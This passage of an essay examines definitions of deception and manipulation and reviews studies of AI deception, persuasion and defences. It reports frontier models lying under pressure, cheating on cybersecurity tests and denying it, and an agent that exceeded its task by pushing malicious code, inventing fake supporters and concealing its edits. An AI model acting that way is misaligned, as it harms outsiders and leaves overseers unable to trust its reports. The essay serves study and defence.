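It is debatable whether T is deceived. T's policy makes sense even if T knows that S also defends when weak. T then puts the chance that S is strong at 90 percent both before and after S acts, and it knows how often it will be wrong, like the judge who convicts the defendants the prosecutor flags. The definition depends only on how T acts, not on how confident T is. One point in the definition's favour is that T would always have learned the truth if S had followed the honest policy of retreating when weak. But on that reasoning S has mainly kept T from gaining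 a true belief, which Mahon would not call deception.

More seriously, the definition requires S to intend T's decision, but not to cause T's false belief or even want it. Suppose a rumour has convinced C that the coin lies tails. He would like to bet on it but has no money. A, who knows that it lies heads, lends him some so that he will bet against her. She intends him to bet, and his bet depends on a false belief that she does not share. By the definition, she has deceived him about the coin, although she did nothing to make him believe "tails". Requiring S's action to cause the false belief could exclude this case. Someone who accepts deception by omission might prefer to keep the definition as it is, since A lets C keep his false belief and profits from it.

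The tests are also harder to apply to a language model than to a small game. Ward and colleagues tried a behavioural version of the intention test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. This version checks whether an agent changes what it does once an outcome is guaranteed. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger of the request more obvious.

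Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is hard to establish what a language model believes. Researchers can vary the situation described in its prompt, but the new prompt may change the model's beliefs or lead it to play a role. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can usually assume that it wants food or safety, but they are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which act as well as talk may be easier to judge, because their actions can contradict what they say.

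### Definitions that leave out the deceiver's mind

Some definitions avoid these difficulties by leaving out the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. *AI Deception* (2023) counts as deception regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs in users and that result from optimising for something other than truth. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. These definitions suit regulators, because a false belief can do the same harm whatever went on inside the system that caused it.

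But they do not reliably separate deception from error. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a language model that has falsely learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks, the model says the emoji exists and links to one of the forums. This answer leads the user away from the truth, so it is deceptive in Tarsney's sense, but the model has only reported what it represents as true. Tarsney could reply that he wants AI-generated content to meet stricter standards than human speech. Thormann also acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception.

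Thormann's own definition of deception uses simplified versions of belief and desire. A system has these if it has separate states for how things are and how they should be, and the two combine to guide its behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies, with its measured and target temperatures, but it cannot deceive anyone because a deceiver must also have beliefs and desires about what another agent believes. The deceiver must act because it wants the other agent to have a false belief or to lack a true one. Because it includes the second case, the definition also covers some concealment.

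Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a simple machine to show why the reason for a behaviour matters. The machine tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deception even though the two tosses are independent. The intention test correctly rules out deception, because guaranteeing an outcome would not change how the coins fall.

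Animals are harder to classify than this machine. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

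### The coin box, case by case

The table below applies the main definitions to variants of the coin story, all with the coin lying heads. When A speaks, C assumes that she has looked into the box, and she earns a fee if he bets on tails. When she only peeks, C at first believes, correctly, that she doesn't know how the coin lies, and he will report her if he finds out that she does. (The formal definition requires C to have a decision of this kind to make.) In the misleading truth variant, A sees that the coin now lies heads and then tells C, "It lay tails when I looked yesterday."

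| What A does | False statement | False belief | Caused by A | Intended by A | Usual definition | With Mahon's evidence condition | Chisholm and Feehan | Kept in the dark (Fallis) | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells C "heads" | No | No | – | – | No | No | No | No | No |
| Peeks while C watches | No | No | – | – | No | No | Yes, by omission | No | No |
| Waits until C has left, then peeks | No | Yes | Partly | Ignorance, at least | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
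| Distracts C, then peeks | No | Yes | Yes | Ignorance, at least | Depends on her aim | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a misleading truth | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bluffs "tails" without having looked | Yes | Yes | Yes | The belief, but not that it is false | Yes | Only about A | Yes | Only about A | Yes |
| Lies, "tails" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

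"Only about A" means that A knowingly gives C the false belief that she has looked, but A has no view on whether C's new belief about the coin is false.

Distraction is the hard case because C's belief stays the same and A makes it false by peeking. In one sense A has caused C's false belief, since it would still be true if she had left the box alone. But she gave him no evidence for it and only kept him from seeing something that would have corrected it, so her action does not meet Mahon's condition. The verdict would change if C thought that A could not be at the box because she was busy talking to him, since her chatter would then be evidence that she had produced.

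A's goal also matters. If she wants C to believe she does not know, she is trying to give him a false belief, and the usual definition of deceiving applies. If she only wants him not to find out that she does, she is trying to conceal something, and his false belief is a by-product.

The intention test does not distinguish these goals. If C were bound to keep believing that A does not know, he would not find out that she does, so A could skip the distraction whichever goal she had. A better test is whether she would be equally content for C to end up unsure. If so, she wanted only to conceal.

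*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a definition under which withholding information is deception if it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. By that standard, A deceives C if he is sure that nothing happened while he was looking away, but not if he suspends judgement, like the warier C described earlier. A does the same thing in both cases, so whether it counts as deception depends on what C tends to assume about events he didn't see.

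If A waits until C has left for reasons of his own, she only takes advantage of his absence. Under the formal definition she still deceives him if she would have peeked at once had he been certain not to report her. If she would have peeked at that moment anyway, she has no intention concerning C and deceives him only in the accidental sense that Chisholm and Feehan allow.

Their categories include even the open peek, because A leaves C without a true belief about the coin. By that standard, people constantly deceive others by not telling them everything they know. To avoid this result, a definition that includes omissions needs some account of what the other person has a right to know.

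### Manipulation

Manipulation is often understood as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Unlike deception, it need not involve a false belief. Suppose A truthfully tells C that all of C's friends have bet on tails and that betting closes in ten seconds. C may rush to bet on tails without looking into the open box, although he believes nothing false.

Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos and earns a reward whenever the user watches. It can show the genre the user prefers, comedy or drama, or it can show something addictive. The user watches in both cases, and under their definition of intent, the program intends that outcome in both. The difference must therefore lie in how the program gets the user to watch. Under Tarsney's test, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. For the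 videos, the test would be whether the user would choose to watch the addictive one after thinking it over.

Another view is that manipulation is intentional trickery. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that this view works well when a person uses an AI system to trick somebody, but less well when a user generates manipulative content without realising it, or when the system itself influences people without having intentions. Tarsney's test does not have this problem because it does not refer to intentions.

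Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deceptive, and that philosophers have therefore defined deception too broadly. Operating on Ben's brain could be an extreme example, since it gives him a false belief without any reason for it. Distracting C might be a milder one, since A affects what C notices rather than what he has reason to believe, and C keeps a belief that has become false.

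### Consent and the right to know

Deception is not always wrong. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand wants the others to believe it is strong. If they do, she has deceived them by every definition in the table, but she has not wronged them, because they agreed to a game in which players bluff.

The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie, strictly speaking, violates the listener's right to judge freely, so a falsehood is not a lie if the listener has given up that right. Listeners can give it up expressly, or tacitly when the falsehood is for their own benefit, as when someone comforts a sick friend. The guest at a surprise party has not agreed to the false story that brings him there, but his friends presume that he would not mind. They may be wrong, and anyone who wants to lie can use the same presumption as an excuse.

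Grotius's definition implies that telling a would-be murderer something false is not lying, because the would-be murderer has lost the right to the truth. Critics find it more natural to call it a lie and then argue about whether it is justified. Most philosophers therefore leave consent and rights out of the definition of lying.

Consent matters for concealment too. The Paul Ekman Group's *Season 2, Episode 18 "Headlock"*, a commentary on a television drama, discusses an undercover agent who hides his identity from the woman he is involved with and says he never told her anything untrue. The commentary rejects this defence, arguing that concealment misleads the other person unless the two have agreed beforehand to keep certain matters private. This rule may be reasonable for couples, but it is too strict for strangers. To take one of Fallis's examples, people do not need a hacker's consent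 to keep their passwords secret.

Sometimes the other person has a right to know, as a defendant has a right to important evidence in his favour. Such a right makes silence wrong and can also make it misleading. If A has promised to tell C whatever she finds out about the coin, C can take her silence as a sign that she has found out nothing. If she then peeks secretly and keeps quiet, she gives him evidence for a false belief, so her silence meets Mahon's condition.

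In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis goes further and argues that silence can be a lie if others can take it as a communication. A Californian court reached a similar conclusion in 1987 about a prospective juror who had stayed silent and kept his hand down in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury.

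## What has been measured in AI agents

To show that an AI agent has deceived someone, researchers must establish what the agent believed, what it was trying to achieve and what its target came to believe. In most experiments with language models, they measure one or two of these and assume the rest.

### Statements under pressure

One way to catch a model lying is to ask about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The researchers ask the model a neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent answers count as the model's belief; otherwise, the model is treated as having no belief on the matter. The researchers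 also use a separate "pressure prompt" to request a text, such as a press statement or grant proposal, that would work better with a false answer. The model counts as lying if this text contradicts its belief, but not if it is merely evasive.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts ask the model to make up statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it stands by a false statement it wrote earlier.

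The method separates honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5 percent, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. None was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the models people use now.

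The benchmark has no listener, so it cannot measure whether anyone ends up with a false belief. Ren and colleagues also build the intention to mislead into the situations and do not check for it. This is reasonable when a model lies to the user, but less clearly so when the user asks for a false press statement, because the user knows the truth and the public exists only in the story. The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission, so a model that misled people with true statements, as the property buyers misled sellers, would pass.

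Researchers can question a model about something it has just done instead of asking what it believes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks and watched for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model is less likely to be ignorant of what it has just done than of poverty statistics, although it can also misdescribe its own work by mistake.

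### Games between agents

The rules of a game settle much of what each player knows and wants. An early example from a game is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private before they move. *AI Deception* describes how Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England to help defend it. The message to Germany contradicts the promise to England, so readers don't have to guess Cicero's plan.

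However, a false message in a game does not always mislead. In the advice game described earlier, eight newer models added their bias to the true figure, but the receiver had learned to subtract it.

A player can also influence another by choosing which facts to reveal. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, on AI for example. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

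The researchers set up the numbers so that the target starts out preferring the wrong proposal. It will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but it will choose the third proposal if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to disclose some facts and withhold others. In half of the conditions, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the other half it has to ask.

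The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal given what it had learned. Later targets were people, who acted either on values the researchers assigned to them or on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
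|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew, it did no better than disclosing facts at random, which would succeed about 7.5 percent of the time. Human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts per game, whereas o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3. o3 could plan with the target's beliefs when given them, but when it had to discover them, it mostly told the target too much. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 lacks a causal model of other minds, but acknowledge that it may instead have trouble with long plans or with a partner that never volunteers anything.

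This weakness did not stop o3 from persuading people. In the second experiment, it asked fewer than one question every two games when the target's mind was hidden, yet it succeeded half the time. Given the same disclosures, the rational program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 percent of those games. People may have volunteered information that the program did not reveal, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could choose the one the persuader wanted. Their choices were almost never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better 19 percent of the time, so o3's success is not evidence that it misled them.

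The results with people are also less solid than those with the program. The 94 percent figure comes from 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in both experiments with people, mostly because the target did not initially prefer the expected proposal.

An earlier MindGames study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), found the same pattern in o1-preview, o3's predecessor, which did better than people when the target's mind was revealed and worse when it was hidden. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and neither study shows whether current models would ask about a target's mind before giving it information.

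### Persuading people

Persuasion trials measure what the target thinks before and afterwards. In the largest comparison with skilled humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Compared with that group, the persuaders raised agreement by these amounts:

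| Persuader | Increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it.

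The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

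Listeners mostly failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A listener who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has little time to inspect them. A count of inaccurate claims cannot distinguish lies from mistakes, and agreement with a policy is not a belief that can be true or false.

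In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The effects on opinions and donations both faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

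In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring deception, because the researchers measured a belief that can be false and instructed the model to produce it. The 3,996 American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could raise belief in the theory substantially, as well as lower it. People who talked to a model promoting a conspiracy found it more informative than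 people who talked to a debunking model found theirs, and they came away trusting AI more.

The results favoured the truth in some ways. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of promotion. Debunking also substantially improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas promotion hardly affected them. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

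In all these trials, people had a conversation about a topic the researchers had picked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to change their minds. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, which correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

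The covert chatbot may have been weak because it could argue only when users happened to raise the subject, rather than because it hid its aim. The open conversation was entirely about that subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in trials have not translated into persuasion outside them. These arguments concern mass opinion and are less reassuring about an agent that picks one person and keeps trying to persuade them.

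### An incident with real people

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents under test in July 2026 tried to deceive real people although nobody had told them to. AISI had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs in total. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

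In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

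With the fake identities, the agent produced evidence for the false conclusion that several independent people supported its code. The editing removed evidence against that conclusion. It is less clear whether the agent deceived the maintainer, who may have seen through the fake supporters, or may have believed in them and rejected the code anyway.

AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond it. The mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed.

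In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type to find out whether the behaviour was a fluke. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent and the other four in at most 1 percent.

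These figures are hard to interpret because the models were also forming beliefs about what the researchers were doing. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought that no real person was involved. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model may therefore have a low rate because it behaves well or because it has noticed that it is being tested.

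### Beyond statements

Most of this work concerns what models say. MindGames comes closest to testing sensing, because a persuader who asks what the target knows is learning about another mind before trying to influence it. The agent in the AISI incident did something similar when it looked up the project's maintainers, and it attempted concealment when it edited its own past activity. But neither case involves the combination in the coin story, where A has to work out both who will see her peek and what each of them will conclude.

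None of these studies tests distraction. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest, suggesting that long, rapid messages may leave listeners less opportunity to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders, because opinions formed with little thought tend not to last, but they did not. Testing whether an agent can keep a person's attention on one thing while it does another, as A does with C, would take a different kind of study, with something for the person to miss.

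### Do the models have beliefs?

Ren and colleagues argue that there is growing evidence that language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, because models use the same fact consistently in different tasks. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Ren and colleagues use consistency as their criterion and leave open whether this is belief in the human sense. Ward and colleagues instead define belief by whether an agent's actions depend on the fact.

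Mythos 5's behavior is a problem for both approaches. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the agent continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but its rate of attack did not change. With all 16 additions, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

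Different tests lead to different conclusions about whether the agent believed the maintainer was real. The MASK benchmark measures beliefs by asking direct questions, and by that test the agent believed that an attack would harm a real person. But in its reasoning during the task, it often stated that the maintainer was simulated. By Ward and colleagues' standard, the attacks are not evidence of either belief, because the agent would have attacked whether it thought the maintainer was real or simulated.

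A sceptic can take this as a sign that the model has no beliefs, only different outputs for different prompts. Smith and colleagues worry that a new prompt may change a model's beliefs or the role it is playing, and that worry applies here too. But people also act against what they say they believe, for example by doing something they know is harmful, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

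Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third account, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated and gave arguments that do not support this. For example, it treated a project file containing instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such tools too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks is responsible, but describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

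Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Do they have intentions?

In the benchmark and most of the persuasion trials, the researchers gave the models their aim. The models in Costello and colleagues' trial, which argued for conspiracy theories on instruction, were in much the same position as a spokesman whose employer tells him to lie to the public. The spokesman still intends the public to believe him. One can also see such a model as an actor reading a part, with the intention belonging to whoever wrote the instructions, but this comparison is weaker because an actor's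 audience knows that it is watching a play.

The incident is better evidence of intention than the trials are, because nobody gave Mythos 5 such an aim. The agent changed its approach when it met resistance, and everything it did served the task. When it didn't go through with an attack in the simulated scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than the harm the attack would do. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the means to an end are intended too. To test whether the invented supporters were such a means, one could give the agent the maintainer's approval at the start and see whether it still invented them. If it didn't, their purpose was to win approval. The result would need careful interpretation, since the same kind of test gave a misleading answer about GPT-4.

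Much of the evidence about both belief and intention comes from the models' own written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify it. The evidence from the fake identities depends less on that reasoning than the rest does. Mythos 5 had created the accounts itself, so it had every reason to know that they did not belong to independent supporters. Even if it took the maintainer for a simulation, it was still trying to give that simulation a false belief.

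## How a target can guard against being misled

A target can sometimes protect itself by becoming cautious, even if it has not worked out what the other agent is doing. When Mythos 5 invented several supporters for its malicious code, the project's maintainer refused the code without needing to know whether the supporters were real.

### Reasoning about the other agent

Knowing what the other agent wants helps a target avoid being misled. A buyer relies on this knowledge when taking a seller's silence as bad news, and so does a director when discounting a manager's exaggerated figures. But this defense works only if the target is right about the other agent.

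In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study targets whose opponents reason one level deeper than the targets do. An agent at level −1 reacts to others without modelling them. An agent at level 0 assumes others are at level −1, an agent at level 1 assumes they are at level 0, and so on. No agent can correctly model a deeper reasoner, because the deeper reasoner's plans already include a model of that agent.

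The main example is a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other, a selfish sender, starts with low offers and raises them when the receiver refuses, up to a limit. Refusing a low offer therefore makes sense only with a selfish sender, because a random sender's offers do not depend on the receiver's answers.

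A selfish sender at level 1 can exploit this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the receiver thinks a selfish sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender produces every sequence of 12 offers with the same probability, (1/11)¹², so a run of very low offers doesn't make the receiver doubt that the sender is random. The thief in the showroom had the same weakness. The sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on how selfish the sender was.

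Alon and colleagues' defence is called ℵ-IPOMDP. The Hebrew letter aleph stands for the opponents that the target cannot model, and IPOMDP is a standard framework for agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. It adds these steps to the receiver's usual reasoning:

1. For each kind of sender it knows, the receiver simulates many games and records the offers and its own winnings.
2. It checks whether the real offers look typical of that kind of sender. One way is to compress the sequence of offers with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A sequence that keeps repeating the same low offer shrinks more than random offers usually do.
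3. It checks whether its real winnings so far fall within the range that the simulations produced.
4. If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.
5. If no kind is left, the receiver concludes that it faces somebody it cannot model, and refuses every further offer.

The last step costs the receiver money too, but the threat of it deters the sender. A level-1 sender can model the receiver and predict what would set off the alarm. In the simulations, it still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver win roughly what a random sender would have given it. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The more selfish of two deceptive senders dealt with the receiver only when the checks were lenient.

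A fairer split can still leave the receiver with less money. Against the less selfish deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's winnings by more than half compared with having no defence. Strict settings also raised false alarms about senders who really were random, so the receiver refused money it should have taken. No single setting was best against every sender.

The alarm shows only that the receiver's model is wrong. The cause could be deception, an innocent mistake by the sender or a bad assumption by the receiver. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia. The basic version goes off even when the receiver wins more than expected. The alarm also needs a series of observations, so it would not help someone buying a single used car.

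### Checking the information

A target can check what the speaker says instead of judging the speaker. Suppose again that the coin lies heads up and that A wants C to bet on tails. The table shows how four kinds of checking would work against the actions from earlier sections. In the last row, A wants to hide from C that she has looked.

| What A does | C looks at the coin himself | C asks several other people | A must prove what she says | A loses a deposit if she says something false |
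|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies or bluffs | Stops it | Helps if they have separate information | Stops it | Deters it if the deposit is large enough |
| Says truthfully, "It lay tails yesterday" | Stops it | Helps if he asks about today | No help, since she may be able to prove it | No help |
| Knows how the coin lies but keeps quiet | Stops it | Helps if they know | Helps if C knows that she could have proved it | No help |
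| Distracts C, then peeks | No help | Helps if someone saw her and tells him | No help | No help |

Several sources are better than one only if their errors are independent. If three people are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three are repeating what A told them, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time. Mythos 5's invented supporters would have counted as several sources, although one agent was behind them all.

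C can discourage lying without checking every announcement. Suppose A earns $10 if C bets on tails, and C checks one in four of her announcements before betting. A lie then earns her $7.50 on average before any penalty, so she loses by lying if the penalty for a failed check is more than $30. Checking a sample could help against AI persuaders, which made far more claims in the trials described above than a listener could look up. But an honest A who had misread the coin would also pay the penalty.

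Rules can make the origin of a message easier to check. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes also need labels, and AI-generated content needs machine-readable marks. Such a mark shows where a message came from but not whether it is true. A missing mark proves little, because someone who wants to deceive has a reason to leave it out.

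None of this protects much against distraction. People check things when they have a question, and a distracted person may not know there is anything to check. If C looks into the box afterwards, he learns that the coin lies heads, but not that A has seen it. To learn that, he would need evidence of what happened while he was not looking, such as a camera recording. A broken seal on the box would show him that somebody had opened it, but not who.

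A friend who keeps watch could also help, but only if he reports what he sees. In A's four-step plan, B wrongly thinks that C saw the peek too, so B would have no reason to mention it even if he were on C's side. C could ask B to report everything, including what seems obvious. C could also stop assuming that nothing happens while he looks away, but then after every interruption, even a harmless one, he would be unsure what A knew.

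### Removing the incentive to deceive

The developers of an AI agent can try to keep it from learning to deceive during training. In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in very small games. One of the games was the war game described earlier, in which S is strong 90 percent of the time and T attacks only if S retreats. S earns an average of 2.9 points per game if it always defends and 2.8 if it honestly retreats when weak. An agent trained only to score points therefore learns to deceive T by defending even when weak.

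Path-specific objectives remove this gain by training S in a version of the game where its move does not affect whether T attacks. S can then improve its score only by making the move that suits its strength, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. It keeps doing so when it plays the real game.

Shielding leaves the link in place and starts from a policy known to be honest. When training finds a policy with a higher score, a program checks it against the formal definition of deception in every possible situation. The new policy replaces the old one only if S would not deceive T in any of them. In the war game, this also produced the best honest policy.

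The methods differed in the second game. S sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends T a report. T then bets on the number. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Without any safeguard, S learned to misreport the number at those times. T still did best by following the reports, because they were right 90 percent of the time.

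With path-specific objectives, S learned nothing, because it could affect its score only through its report and training had removed that effect. T therefore had to guess. The method prevents S from deceiving T by preventing S from influencing T at all, so it also rules out teaching, honest persuasion and coordination. With shielding, S learned to report the true number every time.

These games have only two and six possible situations, so the program could check them all. T's policy was also fixed, and each game lasted a single step. Shielding needs an honest policy to start from, and it inherits any faults in the definition it applies. It would reject A's loan to C in the betting example, even though she did nothing to cause his false belief. It would also accept withholding facts from T if T ended up ignorant but not mistaken.

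Nobody can list every situation a language model might face, and its beliefs are hard to establish. The results from 2025 and 2026 described above, such as those on Ren and colleagues' benchmark, suggest that ordinary training does not reliably make language models honest. Some models did better than others. GPT-5.2, for example, refused to promote conspiracy theories. But comparing finished models does not show which part of their training made the difference.

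The kind of honesty developers train for also matters. Penalising false statements would not discourage true but misleading ones. Rewarding agents for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs would discourage both, but developers would then have to measure what listeners believe, which most of the studies described above did not do.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some uses of AI altogether, including harmful manipulation and deception. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions, all of which must hold:

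- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

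The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

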